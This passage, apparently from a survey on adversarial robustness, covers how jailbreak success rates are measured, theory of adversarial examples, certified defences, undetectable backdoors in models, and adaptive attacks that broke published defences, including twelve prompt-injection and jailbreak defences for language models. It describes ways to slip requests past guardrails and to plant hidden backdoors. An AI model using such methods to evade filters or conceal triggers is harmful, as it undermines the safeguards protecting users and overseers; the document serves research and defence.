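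This casts some doubt on the 83% from repeating plain requests. Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar experiment on the same model, with 100 responses to each of 50 requests at a more ordinary temperature of 0.8. Huang and colleagues' classifier, which Chouldechova and colleagues had also used, gave an ASR of 80%. The refusal-phrase judge gave 100%, the language model judge gave 50%, and one researcher's informal reading gave about 42%. Repeating a request clearly helps an attacker, but probably by less than the classifier's scores suggest.

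*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared the verdicts of language model judges with about 6,600 human labels on the outputs of attacked models. On average the judges did little better than chance, and their accuracy varied with the attack and the model. In one comparison, Best-of-N, which tries many slightly altered versions of a request, had the highest ASR but fell to last place after a correction for false positives. However, people labelled only outputs that another automated judge had flagged as harmful. This left out the plain refusals, which are easy to judge, so the judges would probably score better on a full set of responses.

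Judges can also miss successful attacks. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested three language model judges on 596 human-labelled outputs and found that they detected between 6% and 65% of the successes.

If the judge's error rates are known, it is possible to correct for them by rearranging the formula:

$$a = \frac{\text{ASR} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

For system B this gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5, and system A also comes out at 0.5. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate the error rates from a human-labelled sample and give a formula for the remaining uncertainty. With 100 labelled successes and 100 labelled failures from system B, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 59%, even with unlimited test responses. Detecting a difference of a few points would therefore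 take far more labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also works badly for weak judges. If the TPR is 55% and the FPR 45%, a one-point error in the ASR becomes a ten-point error in the estimate of $a$.

### Requests that aren't harmful

Even with a perfect judge, an attack success rate can be misleading if some of the test requests are harmless. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests meant to violate the usage policies of large AI companies, ten in each of 16 categories. But one of the adult content requests was "How do adult content creators manage their online presence?", which a model can answer without violating any reasonable reading of those policies. In some categories, 80% to 94% of requests were counted as successes without any jailbreak.

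Chu and colleagues had also reported that jailbreaks in the political category succeeded over 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on political campaigning. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests in this category with the policy. One was clearly forbidden, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. Many asked whether the model *could* do something forbidden, such as write campaign materials, but didn't give the details it would need to do it. A model that followed the policy perfectly could get an ASR of 20% by answering the two permitted requests.

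Comparing ASRs across categories is risky even when every request is harmful. If the requests about crime are blunt and those about hate speech are subtle, a higher ASR for hate speech may only reflect a harder test. The comparison would mean more if the requests in each category were a fair sample of what users actually send.

### Which refusals belong to the guardrail

When a guardrail stands in front of a chatbot, a harmful request can fail because the guardrail blocks it or because the chatbot itself refuses. Papers usually report the combined result as if the guardrail had stopped every request. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted the two separately. Anyone who runs the system can do this easily, because the guardrail they tested replaces the response with the same message whenever it blocks something.

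Researchers put the same text-only guardrail in front of two open-weight models that accept images, and used 100 harmful requests for each combination of model and attack. In one setting, the attacker wrote the request in an image, so the guardrail saw only a harmless placeholder. In another, the attacker disguised the request as computer code or formal logic, and the guardrail read the disguised text. The researchers also tried giving the guardrail the original request while the model received the disguised one. A real guardrail would not have the original request, but test software can provide it by accident if it stores both versions.

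| What the guardrail read | Blocked by guardrail | Refused by model | Guardrail's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The original request | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

These shares show whether the guardrail or the model refused, not how much harm the guardrail prevented, since the model might have refused some of the blocked requests anyway. Measuring the guardrail's benefit requires a test without it, and in that test the disguised requests succeeded 39% to 60% of the time. Adding the guardrail lowered the success rate by 9 to 20 percentage points when it read the disguised text, but by 38 to 59 points when it read the original. An evaluator who gave the guardrail the original text would therefore overstate its benefit by a factor of three to six.

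The 0% doesn't mean that the guardrail was bad at recognising harmful requests. In a related test on a third model, it blocked all 100 plainly written requests when they were sent as text, but none when they were sent as images, because it never received the images. It blocked no harmless images for the same reason. A guardrail that could read images blocked 99 out of 100 requests in each form. Zhang and colleagues also checked the software of four other test systems and a benchmark. They found several places where the original request could easily reach a defence by accident, but no published results that had been inflated by this.

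### Checklists since 2019

Researchers were giving advice on these problems before chatbots became common. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues published a long checklist for people testing defences against adversarial examples. Besides a precise threat model and adaptive attacks, it calls for the release of code and trained models, and for accuracy on clean inputs. Several items are ways to catch a broken attack:

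- An attack with many steps should do better than one with a single step.
- A larger perturbation budget should increase the success rate, and a large enough one should bring accuracy down to random guessing.
- Doubling the number of steps should make no difference. If it does, the attack had not finished.
- Attacks that use the model's gradients should do better than attacks that don't. If they do worse, the defence is probably hiding useful gradients without removing the weakness.

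Under the checklist, an input also counts as robust only if it survives every attack tried, and the average over inputs is taken after that. The same issue arose with the two jailbreak templates. If two attacks each fool a classifier on a different half of the images, its robust accuracy is zero, although each attack alone would suggest 50%.

Carlini and colleagues warned that their list was "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless defence could satisfy every item, and some of the strongest defences of the time did not. They also expected common mistakes to change, and later lists cover problems that rarely arise with image labels. Chouldechova and colleagues ask researchers to define what they are measuring, make sure the estimands are comparable, check that the test requests are really harmful, and report the judge's performance separately for each model and attack. Nguyen and colleagues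 add a baseline in which the plain request gets as many attempts as the attack, and ask researchers to save all responses so that others can judge them again.

Comparing success rates also requires checking what access each attacker had. In *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations of a model's decisions, and found that "black-box" could mean very different levels of access. Some attackers saw only a label, while others saw the gradient of the output but not the parameters. In one study, an attacker copying a classifier of handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy with 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 label queries.

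Other researchers avoid the problem by fixing the conditions in advance. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) limits every attack it compares to a single user message and gives competing techniques the same number of queries. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) also sets out beforehand what each possible result would mean.

Chouldechova and colleagues' requirements apply only when somebody uses success rates to say that one system is safer, or one attack stronger, than another. Red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its faults, often aims only to show that an attack exists, and one convincing example is enough for that. Nasr and colleagues said explicitly that they were not trying to compare the twelve defences they broke.

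### Rewriting a vague claim

Suppose a company says its chatbot's filter blocks 95% of jailbreaks. This leaves out which jailbreaks, how many attempts and what counts as a success. The claim could be true even if the filter hardly protects anyone. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 99.4% chance of getting through at least once.

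A version that another team could test might read as follows, with invented figures:

- Claim: with the filter on, an attacker with 100 attempts per request gets a successful answer to at most 20% of forbidden requests. Without it, the company's own testers succeeded on 60% with the same number of attempts.
- System: named versions of the filter and the chatbot, with published settings. The filter reads only what the attacker sends.
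- Attacker: a user who knows how the filter works and may design attacks against it, but who can only send text and read the replies. Practice on other requests is unlimited.
- Requests: 200 drawn at random from a published list. Two reviewers have agreed that answering any request on the list would break the company's written policy.
- Success: the reply gives specific, usable help with the request. The attacker submits one reply per request, and two people judge it without knowing whether the filter was on. A third settles disagreements.
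- Honest users: the filter blocks at most 1% of a random sample of 10,000 ordinary messages.
- Records: the company saves all replies and counts the filter's blocks separately from the chatbot's refusals.

Another team could now draw 200 new requests from the list and try its own attack. If the true figure were 20% or less, the chance of 55 or more successes would be below 1%, so that result would be strong evidence against the claim. Thirty successes would not prove the claim, because the team's attack might have been weak. But if the same team then attacked a rival's filter under the same rules and with equal effort, it could reasonably compare the two results.

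## What theory proves about attacks and defences

Most theorems about why attacks succeed assume artificial data, such as points on a sphere, because nobody can write down the distribution of real photographs. Certified defences avoid this problem by checking one real image at a time, though only against one kind of change. The theorems about filters and hidden backdoors rely on cryptographic assumptions that are widely trusted but unproven.

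### Errors close to almost every point

A classifier can be right 99% of the time even though almost every input is very close to a point it gets wrong. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) proved in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* that this has to happen for one artificial dataset. The classifier had to tell which of two spheres a point was on. The spheres had the same centre, radii of 1 and 1.3, and many dimensions, so each point was a list of, say, 500 numbers.

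Suppose a classifier gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong. The argument then goes as follows.

1. The squares of a point's $n$ coordinates add up to 1, so each coordinate is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.045 when $n$ is 500. Whichever direction we call "up", nearly all of the sphere therefore lies close to the equator.
2. The errors could form any shape. The shape that stays farthest from the rest of the sphere, on average, is a round cap, like the ice around the North Pole. This is a known theorem of geometry, called an isoperimetric inequality.
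3. The height of a random point roughly follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n}$. A normal variable is more than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean 1% of the time, so a cap with 1% of the sphere begins at a height of about $2.33/\sqrt{500}$, or 0.10.
4. Since most points are near the equator, they are about 0.10 from the cap on average. Errors of any other shape would be closer still.

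For comparison, two random points on this sphere are about 1.41 apart. On an ordinary globe, a polar cap that covers 1% of the surface is about 1.4 radii from the average point, so three-dimensional intuition is misleading here.

For an error rate $\mu$, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{Q(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $Q$ is the inverse normal distribution function. A standard normal variable is below $Q(p)$ with probability $p$, so $Q(0.99)$ is 2.33. Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a million only doubles the distance, from 0.10 to 0.21.

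Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network on 50 million of these points. It made no errors on 20 million random test points, but an attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere.

The theorem does not apply to a classifier with no errors. One simple network in the same study made no errors when it had unlimited training data, and *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that uses a modest amount of data to produce a classifier for the same spheres that is nearly perfect, even under attack.

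Real images also allow more robustness than spheres do. For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contained 1% of the images but lay at an average distance of 6.59 from the images. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. Geometry doesn't force a network's errors to be that close, so something else must be responsible for much of the weakness. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also treats the sphere result as a warning about geometry that doesn't prove robustness is impossible for real images.

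### How spread out the images are

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a similar theorem for images, with every colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. They measured a change by its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. The theorem applies to any class that the classifier assigns to at most half of all possible images. A random image from this class is either already misclassified, or can be misclassified after a change of length at most $\epsilon$, with probability at least

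$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}$$

Here $U$ is the highest density of the class. If the class is spread evenly over all possible images, $U$ is 1, and a change of length 1 is enough for at least 99.97% of its images. This change is small, since the longest possible change to a CIFAR-10 image has length 55.

But real photographs are not spread out like this, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, whereas almost all possible images look like random noise. Even if the images of a class filled a cube half as wide in every direction, $U$ would be $2^{3072}$, and the theorem would guarantee nothing until the length reached about 18, which is equivalent to moving every colour value by a third of the scale. The formula is also useless for the common limit of 8/255 per colour value, where it gives a negative probability even when $U$ is 1.

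Shafahi and colleagues also showed that a large number of pixels is not enough to make attacks easy. They proved that if handwritten digits are enlarged by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, the change needed to fool every possible classifier grows in proportion to the width of the image. In an experiment, they found CIFAR-10 photographs far easier to attack than enlarged digits with about as many values per image, both with and without adversarial training. They concluded that the complexity of the images matters more than their size.

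Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) argue in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that the pessimistic theorems are too general to apply to natural images, and point out that people are quite robust at vision. They prove that whether a robust classifier exists depends on whether the data are concentrated in small parts of the input space. This makes robustness possible in principle, though training still has to find the right classifier.

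### The need for more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a model with two classes, in which each example is a list of $d$ numbers. An example is the centre of its class plus large random noise, with a standard deviation proportional to $d^{1/4}$. A single labelled example is still enough to learn a classifier with 99% accuracy, because the classifier can combine weak evidence from all $d$ numbers. If an attacker may change every number by up to $\epsilon$, however, the learner needs a number of examples roughly proportional to $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$, and no learning method can do much better.

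A rough calculation explains this result. Averaging $n$ examples gives an estimate of the centre that is wrong by about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ in each number, and the classifier uses this estimate as its weights. On an ordinary example, the evidence for the right class totals about $d$. By moving every number against its weight, the attacker can remove about $\epsilon d\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ of that evidence, mostly by exploiting errors in the weights. The classifier stays correct only if $n$ is larger than about $\epsilon^2\sigma^2$, which is proportional to $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$.

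Something similar may happen with photographs. When Schmidt and colleagues used adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the network had 47% accuracy on attacked test images, about 50 points lower than on attacked training images. But the gap depends on the type of data. In a second model, where every number is either +1 or −1, the learner can remove the gap by rounding each input to the nearer of the two values. This may be why researchers have had more success with handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white.

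The extra examples may not need labels. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a classifier trained on a few labelled examples predicts the labels of many others and is then trained on those predictions. This gives high robust accuracy in Schmidt and colleagues' first model. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) found that about as many examples are needed as before, but hardly any need labels. This makes the requirement easier to meet, since unlabelled photographs are simple to collect.

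### Accuracy against robustness

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) showed that some loss can be unavoidable even with unlimited data. In the paper's model, each example has one strong feature, which matches the label 95% of the time, and many weak ones.

Each of 10,000 weak features might have a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the right label and a standard deviation of 1. One such feature is almost useless, but the average of all of them points to the right label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can move each feature by 0.06 can change its mean from 0.03 to −0.03, and the average then points to the wrong label 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 barely affects it.

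After such an attack, an example with a correct strong feature looks exactly like an ordinary example of the other class with an incorrect strong feature, so no classifier can get both right. The strong feature is correct in 95% of each class and incorrect in 5%, a ratio of 19 to 1, so each percentage point of ordinary error allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% ordinary accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

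*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proves that if examples of different classes are always at least a minimum distance apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust to small changes. This is consistent with Tsipras and colleagues' theorem that accuracy and robustness conflict, because the classes in their theorem overlap. If photographs of cats and trucks are well separated, the loss of accuracy on real images probably comes from the training method or a shortage of data.

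### Patterns that people can't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that real photographs also contain weak but useful features. They call a feature useful if it is correlated with the label, and robust if the correlation survives any change the attacker is allowed to make. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use fragile features as readily as robust ones.

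To test this, they slightly altered each training image so that an ordinary network would put it in a different class, and then gave it that wrong label. A picture of a cat might be changed so that the network classified it as a dog, and then labelled "dog". Almost all the images looked mislabelled to a person. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

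On CIFAR-10, where guessing is right 10% of the time, the new network was right 63.3% of the time when the wrong labels were chosen at random. In a harder version, every image of a class received the same wrong label, so the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The network was still right 43.7% of the time, compared with 95.3% for one trained on the original data. The small alterations must therefore have contained real information about the classes. This would also help explain transfer, because networks trained on similar data are likely to learn the same fragile patterns.

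The experiment shows that fragile features are one cause of adversarial examples, but not that they are the only one. Ilyas and colleagues themselves mention adversarial examples that don't use such features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the fragile features are, arguing that if they were as useful as ordinary ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone.

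### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can be added to any classifier. It classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved how much the image can be altered without changing that answer.

Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the noise added to each colour value, $p_A$ the probability of the most common answer on a noisy copy, and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. No change of Euclidean length less than $R$ can alter the answer, where

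$$R = \frac{s}{2}\,\bigl(Q(p_A) - Q(p_B)\bigr)$$

For instance, with $s = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is $0.25 \times (1.28 + 1.28)$, or about 0.64.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and a small change to the image moves the cloud slightly. We know only that the classifier gives answer A on 90% of the cloud. In the worst case, the boundary between A and the other answer is a flat surface at right angles to the attacker's change, 1.28 standard deviations from the centre. The attacker has to move the centre of the cloud to this surface before A loses its majority. With a standard deviation of 0.5, that distance is $1.28 \times 0.5 = 0.64$. Cohen and colleagues proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about the classifier.

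A change of length 0.64 can alter a single colour value by 163 levels out of 255, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by almost 3 levels each. The usual attack, which may move every value by 8 levels, can make a change of length 1.74. To certify an image against a change that large with the same noise, the classifier would have to give the same answer on 99.975% of noisy copies.

More noise allows a larger radius but makes images harder to recognise. These are Cohen and colleagues' best results at each radius on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes:

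| Length of change | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

A certificate leaves several things uncovered:

- Larger changes. Even a slight rotation can exceed the radius.
- Wrong answers. The certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. Someone who poisoned the training data might make the classifier reliably wrong.
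- Refusals. The program gives no answer when the vote is too close, and an attacker can sometimes force this with a change inside the certified radius.
- Bad luck. Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies per image, which left up to a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. This took 15 seconds for each CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for each ImageNet image.

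### Certificates in 2026

Lipschitz networks, which are designed to limit how fast their outputs can change with the input, are now a strong competitor to randomised smoothing. Suppose that moving an image by some distance changes each class's score by at most that distance. If the top class leads by 1, no change to the image shorter than 0.5 can put another class ahead. This certificate is deterministic and requires only one run of the network. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) lists smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the two leading approaches for changes measured by Euclidean length.

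Lipschitz networks used to be hard to scale up, but *LipNeXt* (2026) extends them to a billion parameters. It also argues that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too high for security-critical uses. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) speeds up smoothing by replacing much of the repeated sampling with a calculation. It certifies nearly ten times as fast as standard smoothing and has higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

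### Filters for language models

Companies often put a small, fast filter in front of a chatbot to block dangerous prompts. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models, no such filter can work.

The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to solve. In the classic version, the solver has to square a number many times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by the product of two large primes. The puzzle's maker knows the primes and can take a shortcut.

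In the proof, an attacker locks a forbidden request in a puzzle that looks like a string of random bits. A program that writes innocent prompts needs random bits to choose among possible words, and the attacker gives this program the puzzle in place of the random bits. The language model recovers the puzzle from the wording of the resulting prompt, solves it and carries out the request. A filter that doesn't run long enough to solve the puzzle can't distinguish this prompt from a harmless one.

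The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that innocent prompts are varied and that the filter is much faster than the model. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, even a slower filter fails, as long as one-way functions exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography needs them. Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters that check a model's answers, but they use an artificial standard of harm, in which an answer is harmful if it hides a certain kind of puzzle.

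Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe, but their proof doesn't show this for ordinary chatbots. They admit that their model is contrived, since it looks for hidden puzzles and obeys them. The theorem rules out a filter guaranteed to work for every model, though a filter may still stop most attacks on a particular chatbot.

*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) reaches a negative result about defences that rewrite prompts, without using cryptography. Suppose that similar prompts get similar rewrites and that safe prompts pass through unchanged. A prompt on the border of safety has safe prompts right next to it, so it must also pass through unchanged. Under some further conditions, certain unsafe prompts beyond the border remain unsafe after rewriting. A filter that blocks prompts doesn't fit these assumptions, and the paper doesn't claim that its result applies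 to one.

*LLM Censorship* (2023) points out a more practical difficulty, which is that a user can combine several permitted answers into a forbidden one.

### Backdoors that no test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could plant a backdoor in the classifier, then charge applicants to learn which slight change to their details, perhaps to the last digits of the loan amount, guarantees approval.

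One way to hide the backdoor uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. The classifier behaves normally unless an application contains a valid signature hidden in its less important details. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application that triggers the backdoor. This works for any model, and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that it requires only the existence of one-way functions. But it hides the backdoor only from someone who queries the classifier, and a bank that inspected the classifier's internals might notice the signature check.

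Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed backdoors that remain hidden from an inspector who has all the parameters and training data. The company trains the classifier honestly but chooses the random numbers used in training so that they contain a secret pattern. Detecting the pattern would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. For one type of model the problem is continuous learning with errors, and for another it is sparse principal component analysis, which means finding a faint pattern in noisy data.

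*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that these constructions apply only to networks with a single layer and weights drawn from a known random distribution. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers much larger models, but relies on a way of scrambling programs that is still far too slow for practical use. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* extends the idea to deep networks without assuming that any computational problem is hard, because the models with and without a backdoor are statistically almost the same.

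These results also limit what robustness tests can show. Suppose a training method produces perfectly robust classifiers. If someone can plant an undetectable backdoor in those classifiers, there is a classifier that no efficient test can distinguish from a robust one but that can be fooled on every input. A bank therefore can't establish that the classifier it receives is robust just by testing it.

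The bank can still add randomised smoothing, because Cohen and colleagues' proof assumes nothing about the original classifier. The certificate then applies only to the smoothed classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues found that this defence works only if the bank knows how large the trigger can be, because a company that expects the noise can design a larger trigger. They also proved that a backdoor based on signatures can survive if the bank trains the classifier for a few more steps. The bank could also supply the random numbers itself and demand proof that the company trained the classifier correctly, but at present this would take far more computation than the training.

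*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) studies whether we can remove a backdoor without finding it, and gives an example from arithmetic. Suppose a program for adding numbers is wrong on 15% of inputs. To add $x$ and $y$, we can pick a random number $u$, use the program to calculate $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then use it to add the results. The three steps are all correct about 61% of the time, so the most common answer over many repetitions is almost certainly correct, even if someone had sabotaged the program specifically for $x$ and $y$. This works because adding $u$ to one number and subtracting it from the other leaves the sum unchanged, a property with no obvious equivalent for loan applications or photographs.

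## Published defences attacked again

Most published defences have no proof of robustness. Their designers test them against attacks and report the results, leaving other researchers to try stronger attacks. Since 2017, several teams have attacked whole groups of defences at once and overcome most of the reported protection.

### Ten detectors

By 2017, most attempts to make networks classify adversarial examples correctly had failed, so researchers tried to detect these examples instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers. They considered an attacker who doesn't know about the detector, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows how the defender trained it but has neither the finished detector nor the exact training data.

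Six of the ten defences did much worse than researchers had believed, even when the attacker didn't know about them. Against an attacker with full knowledge, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images such as handwritten digits.

One of the ten defences, by Grosse and colleagues, retrains the classifier with an extra class for adversarial examples. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of the adversarial examples that Carlini and Wagner had made for the original network. They then ran the same attack on the retrained network, aiming for a particular wrong digit each time. The attack succeeded on every image, and each image also escaped detection because the network gives an image only one label. The average change to an image, measured by Euclidean length, only had to grow by about 10%, from 2.05 to 2.26.

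When the detector is a separate network, the attacker has to fool two networks at once. Carlini and Wagner combined them into a single function that outputs the class "adversarial" whenever the detector flags the input, and attacked that function like an ordinary classifier. This also worked every time on the detector they describe. They warn that the most obvious choice of function often makes a defence look much stronger than it is.

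### Obfuscated gradients

PGD follows the gradient at every step, so it fails if the gradient is zero, random or misleading, even when there are plenty of misclassified images within the budget. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, describes three ways in which a defence can cause this, deliberately or not:

- Shattered gradients: the defence includes a step such as rounding, for which the gradient is wrong or doesn't exist.
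- Stochastic gradients: the defence alters the image or the network at random, so the gradient for one random choice is a poor guide to the next.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients: the defence performs a very long chain of calculations, and the gradient becomes tiny or enormous on the way back through it.

Thermometer encoding, which shatters gradients, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, because it is greater than 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.6. The code for 0.68 is the same, so a tiny change usually doesn't alter what the network receives. A change to 0.71 does, but the gradient doesn't reflect this. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner kept the real encoding when running the network but used a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong at each step but accurate enough to guide the attack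 over many steps.

The thermometer encoding paper reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, and 80% with adversarial training. The new attack reduced these figures to 0% and 30%, with the same budget of about 8/255. Adversarial training alone gives nearly 50%, so adding the encoding made the network less robust. The network had been trained against the paper's own weaker attack and did not learn to resist a stronger one.

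Another defence randomly resizes each image and adds a border. Its designers' strongest attack reduced accuracy to 32.8%, and they thought that an attack covering many more of the random choices would be computationally impossible. A later attack only had to average the gradient over a sample of random choices at each step to reduce accuracy to zero, even though an attack counted as successful only if the network got the image wrong all ten times it was tested.

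These were two of nine defences at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partly, while staying within the limits in the original papers. The claims of the other two defences, PGD adversarial training and a variant of it, survived. The variant's designers had claimed only about 16% accuracy, at half the usual budget.

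The original evaluation of thermometer encoding contained evidence of the problem. An adversarially trained network using the defence had 80% accuracy under a white-box attack but only 67% under a transfer attack. A white-box attack should never do worse than a transfer attack, so the white-box attack in that evaluation must have been a poor one.

### Adaptive tests that were too weak

The remedy was for designers to attack their own defences adaptively. Hardly any did so in 2017, about a third in 2018, and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen defences they examined from leading conferences, although the designers of almost all of them had run adaptive tests. They chose defences that illustrated different ideas and reported the results for all of them.

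One of the thirteen defences obfuscates gradients on purpose. In each layer of the network, it keeps only the largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which values are largest, so the network's outputs change abruptly. With adversarial training, its reported accuracy under attack was 50.0%. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image, which smooths out the abrupt changes, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

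Another defence adds noise to an image and checks how much the network's scores change. Ordinary attacks tend to produce images that are either barely misclassified, so that noise easily changes the label, or misclassified with unusual confidence. The defence tests for both, and its designers claimed that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues picked an ordinary photograph of another class and altered the image until the network gave it nearly the same scores as that photograph. The simpler version of the detector caught 17% of these images. After Tramèr and colleagues also allowed for the noise, it caught none, although it still raised false alarms about ordinary images.

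Some weaknesses were easy to exploit. One classifier depended so much on random sampling that it mislabelled an unaltered digit 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same image until it was mislabelled.

The successful attacks used known techniques and were simpler than those the designers had tried. Many designers had reused an attack that broke some earlier defence, without adapting it to their own defence. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences. They left open the possibility that better versions of some of the ideas behind the defences might still help.

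### Attackers who see only outputs

Tramèr and colleagues assumed an attacker with full knowledge of each defence. A defence that fails under that assumption might still stop an attacker who sees only its outputs. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) tested this in *Beware the Black-Box* on nine defences, four of which were among the thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues attacked. Their main attacker trains a substitute model on the defended classifier's outputs, then uses adversarial examples made for the substitute against the defence. They gave this attacker between 1% and 100% of the original training images.

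All nine defences faced the same kinds of attacker, and nearly all used the same network design, so this study allows comparisons that the others don't. The measure was how much each defence improved accuracy on adversarial examples over an undefended network. For seven of the nine, the improvement was less than 25 percentage points.

Mahmood and colleagues said they weren't trying to show that any defence was broken. A defence can also show only a small gain because there was little room for improvement, as when the undefended network already classifies 99% of the altered images correctly. Mahmood and colleagues also left out attacks that rely only on queries and build no substitute model, because these do badly against randomised defences. Tramèr and colleagues had found that query attacks can do as well as gradient attacks if they run for long enough, so a defence that did well in this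 study might still fail against query attacks.

### Twelve defences for language models

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues argued that researchers working on language models had forgotten these lessons. Designers were testing their defences on fixed lists of old attacks, or with general-purpose attacks that they hadn't adapted and had run on small budgets. Nasr and colleagues chose twelve defences from the four families described earlier (prompting, training, filtering and secret checks) and used four types of attacker:

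- Gradient-based: a program uses the model's internals to choose changes to the text. This is unreliable for language, because words can't change by small amounts, and the team used it on only one defence.
- Reinforcement learning: a language model writes attacks, receives a score for each, and learns from the scores.
- Search: a language model keeps rewriting the most promising earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario.
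- Human: more than 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

Most of the defences had originally reported success rates near zero. For most of them, the new rates were above 90%:

- Prompting: search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both of the prompt injection defences discussed earlier. Against the third defence, an automatically optimised instruction that is meant to prevent jailbreaks, reinforcement learning reached 98% and the gradient attack 96%.
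- Training: MetaSecAlign had a reported rate of 2% under static prompt injections, and search raised it to 96%. Reinforcement learning succeeded in every case against StruQ, another prompt injection defence, and against Circuit Breakers, which is for jailbreaks.
- Filtering: search reached 90% or more against three detectors, but only 71% against a fourth, PIGuard.
- Secret checks: Data Sentinel is the defence that asks a model to repeat a secret code word. Reinforcement learning got past it and made the model do a different task from the one assigned, with over 80% accuracy, which is about what an undefended model achieves. Search reached 95% against the other defence, MELON.

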